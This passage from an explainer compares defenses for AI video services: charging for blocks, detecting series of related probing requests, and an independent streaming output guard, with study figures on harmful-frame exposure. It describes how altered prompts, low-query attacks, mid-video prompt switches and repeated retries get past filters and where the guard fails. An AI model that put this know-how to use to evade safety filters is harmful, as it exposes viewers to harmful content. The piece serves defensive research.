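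The filter's verdicts might help distinguish honest users from attack programs. Blacklight ignores them, but a video service could count how often a series of similar requests switches between blocked (B) and passed (P). An honest user who rewords a blocked prompt until it works, and then improves the video, might produce B B B P P P, which has one switch. An attack program that gets a harmless video has to move back toward the filter's limit, so it might produce B P B P P B, which has four switches. No published study seems to have tested this on a video service. An inconsistent filter would also produce extra switches for people who resend the same prompt.

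As with false blocks, even a fairly accurate detector could mostly flag honest people. Suppose, using invented rates, that 100 of a service's 100,000 customers are probing its filters, and that a detector flags 90% of them and 0.5% of everyone else. It would flag 90 attackers and about 500 honest customers, so only 15% of the flagged accounts would belong to attackers. A flag might therefore justify slowing an account down or having a person review it, but not suspending it automatically.

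Recent video attacks also need so few queries that they can finish before a detector has much evidence. Li and colleagues expect the provider to clear Blacklight's record every day or two. Suppose a detector recognizes a series at the sixth query and the provider clears the record daily. An attacker who sends five queries a day would need 200 days for an attack with 1,000 queries, but only 24 days for one with 120 and 2 days for one with nine. Keeping the record longer would slow this attacker, but it would also mean storing customers' requests for longer.

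The privacy risk is greater for prompts than for Blacklight's images. Someone with access to a table of hashed prompts could hash likely sentences and look for matches. Embeddings are a greater risk than hashes because they must preserve a prompt's meaning to be useful. Comparing requests across accounts can also leak information between users, as a shared rejection cache does.

### Checking the video independently

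If a second filter checks only the video, an attacker gains less from finding wording that gets past the input filter. The two filters must also make different mistakes. If the output filter relied on the prompt to interpret the video, the same wording could get past both.

Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, a study from November, tested this on streaming video, in which the model releases each short piece, or chunk, as soon as it is ready. Cao also led the earlier experiment with shuffled frames. Streaming makes output filtering harder, because viewers may already have seen the harmful part by the time a filter reacts. The researchers therefore measured *exposure*, the number of harmful frames that the viewer sees before the video stops:

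E = h_ν + h_(ν+1) + … + h_(τ−1)

Here h is the number of harmful frames in a chunk, ν is the first harmful chunk, and τ is the chunk at which the guard stops the video. If the guard never stops the video, the sum runs to the end of the video.

The videos had 7 chunks and 81 frames, at 16 frames per second. Suppose each chunk from chunk 4 onward has 10 harmful frames. Without a guard, the viewer's exposure is 40 harmful frames. The guard acts before a chunk is released, so if it stops the video at chunk 6, the viewer has seen only chunks 4 and 5 of the harmful part, and the exposure is 20. If it stops the video at chunk 4, the exposure is 0.

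The guard first uses a small scoring model, which takes 1.8 milliseconds to estimate how risky the chunk is from values the video model has already computed. If the score is above a threshold, a larger model that can interpret video takes about a third of a second to examine the frames and stops the stream if it finds harm. On harmless videos, the larger model examined an average of only 5.3 out of 81 frames.

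### What the guard caught after the text filter had failed

The text filter in this study looked excellent at first. It blocked 366 of 374 unsafe requests and none of 225 harmless ones, and the 8 unsafe requests it missed produced no harmful frames. The researchers then tested 154 requests that had been altered so that the filter passed them:

| Defense | Average exposure, in frames | Videos with no exposure |
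|---|---|---|
| None, or only the text filter | 14.93 | 66.2% |
| Image classifier on every frame | 3.69 | 86.4% |
| Guard | 2.59 | 87.7% |
| Larger model on every chunk | 1.67 | 92.2% |

The guard reduced average exposure to harmful video by 83%, from almost a second to about a sixth of a second. But these averages include many videos that showed no harmful frames. The percentages imply that about 52 of the 154 videos showed harmful frames without the guard and about 19 did with it, so the guard prevented all exposure in roughly two thirds of the harmful cases. The remaining 19 videos still showed an average of about 21 harmful frames, or 1.3 seconds.

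The guard did nothing to reduce exposure to disturbing imagery that started immediately, which averaged 6.29 frames for these altered requests. The early start can't fully explain this, because the guard cut exposure from 59.13 frames to 4.39 on unaltered requests for the same kind of video. Cao and colleagues found that the larger model did about as badly when it examined every chunk. Calling it more often therefore wouldn't help, and the guard would need a model that recognizes this kind of content better.

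The guard was also weaker when users changed their request in the middle of a video. Exposure fell from 10.93 frames to only 6.63, whereas it fell to 1.48 when the larger model examined every chunk. The scoring model reads the video model's internal state, which still reflected the harmless opening after the picture had begun to change.

A guard that checks the output can catch harm that no text filter could be expected to predict. The researchers wrote 130 ordinary requests about boxing, slaughterhouses and life-drawing classes. The text filter blocked 20.8% of them, although they asked for nothing harmful, and 23.8% produced videos that the automatic judge classified as harmful. The guard reduced average exposure from 9.68 frames to 4.21.

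These figures come from an automatic judge of what is harmful, and the larger model in the guard is also part of that judge, which could make the guard look better than it is. To check for this, the researchers had 50 people review 790 chunks. People considered 96.1% of the chunks the judge labeled harmful to be at least arguably harmful, and the judge detected 82.8% of all the chunks people considered at least arguably harmful. In 70 complete videos judged by people, the guard reduced the number of frames shown after harm began from 48.6 to 3.1, so the main result doesn't seem to depend on the automatic judge.

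### Repeated attempts and finished clips

Repeated attempts increase exposure even with an independent check. When an attacker could resend the same prompt after the guard stopped a video, total exposure rose from 2.53 frames to 8.28. Even with the larger model running on every chunk, it rose from 0.91 to 2.34. A limit on repeated requests would therefore be useful.

An attacker also learns more from a stopped stream than from an ordinary output block, because they have seen everything up to the stop and can guess what triggered the guard. Neither a uniform message nor a delay would hide this.

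Most commercial services partly avoid both problems because they deliver a finished clip. If they find harm in any chunk, they can withhold the whole video. They also have less reason to limit checks. In the study, running the larger model on every chunk took 1.85 seconds per video, compared with 13.1 seconds to generate it. That added about 14% to the generation time, and the guard reduced this to about 4%. Both times might differ for a commercial model, but checking the whole clip would probably still take much less time than generating it.

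### Comparing the three defenses

| Defense | Cost to the provider | Harm to honest users | Tests on video services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges and suspensions | very little, apart from appeals | paying for false blocks, or losing an account | in use at Runway, with no published measurement of the effect on attacks |
| Detecting related requests | storing and comparing recent requests | suspicion of people who revise prompts, and less privacy | none published; Blacklight was tested on image classifiers |
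| Independent output check | extra computing for every video | occasional blocks of harmless videos | open-source streaming models, but no commercial service |

The guard interrupted only 1 of 225 harmless videos, or 0.4%, but with a sample this small, the true rate could be as high as about 2.5%. The videos also showed everyday scenes rather than scenes such as boxing matches, which are more likely to set off a filter. Cao and colleagues tested only models built on the same underlying video model, so the guard might do worse on others.

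Charges for blocked requests, suspensions and the detection of related requests all depend on the attacker making failed attempts that the provider can see. They don't stop someone who copies a working prompt from a forum, because the first request passes the input filter, leaving no block to charge for and no series of requests to detect. Only a check on the video can still stop it.
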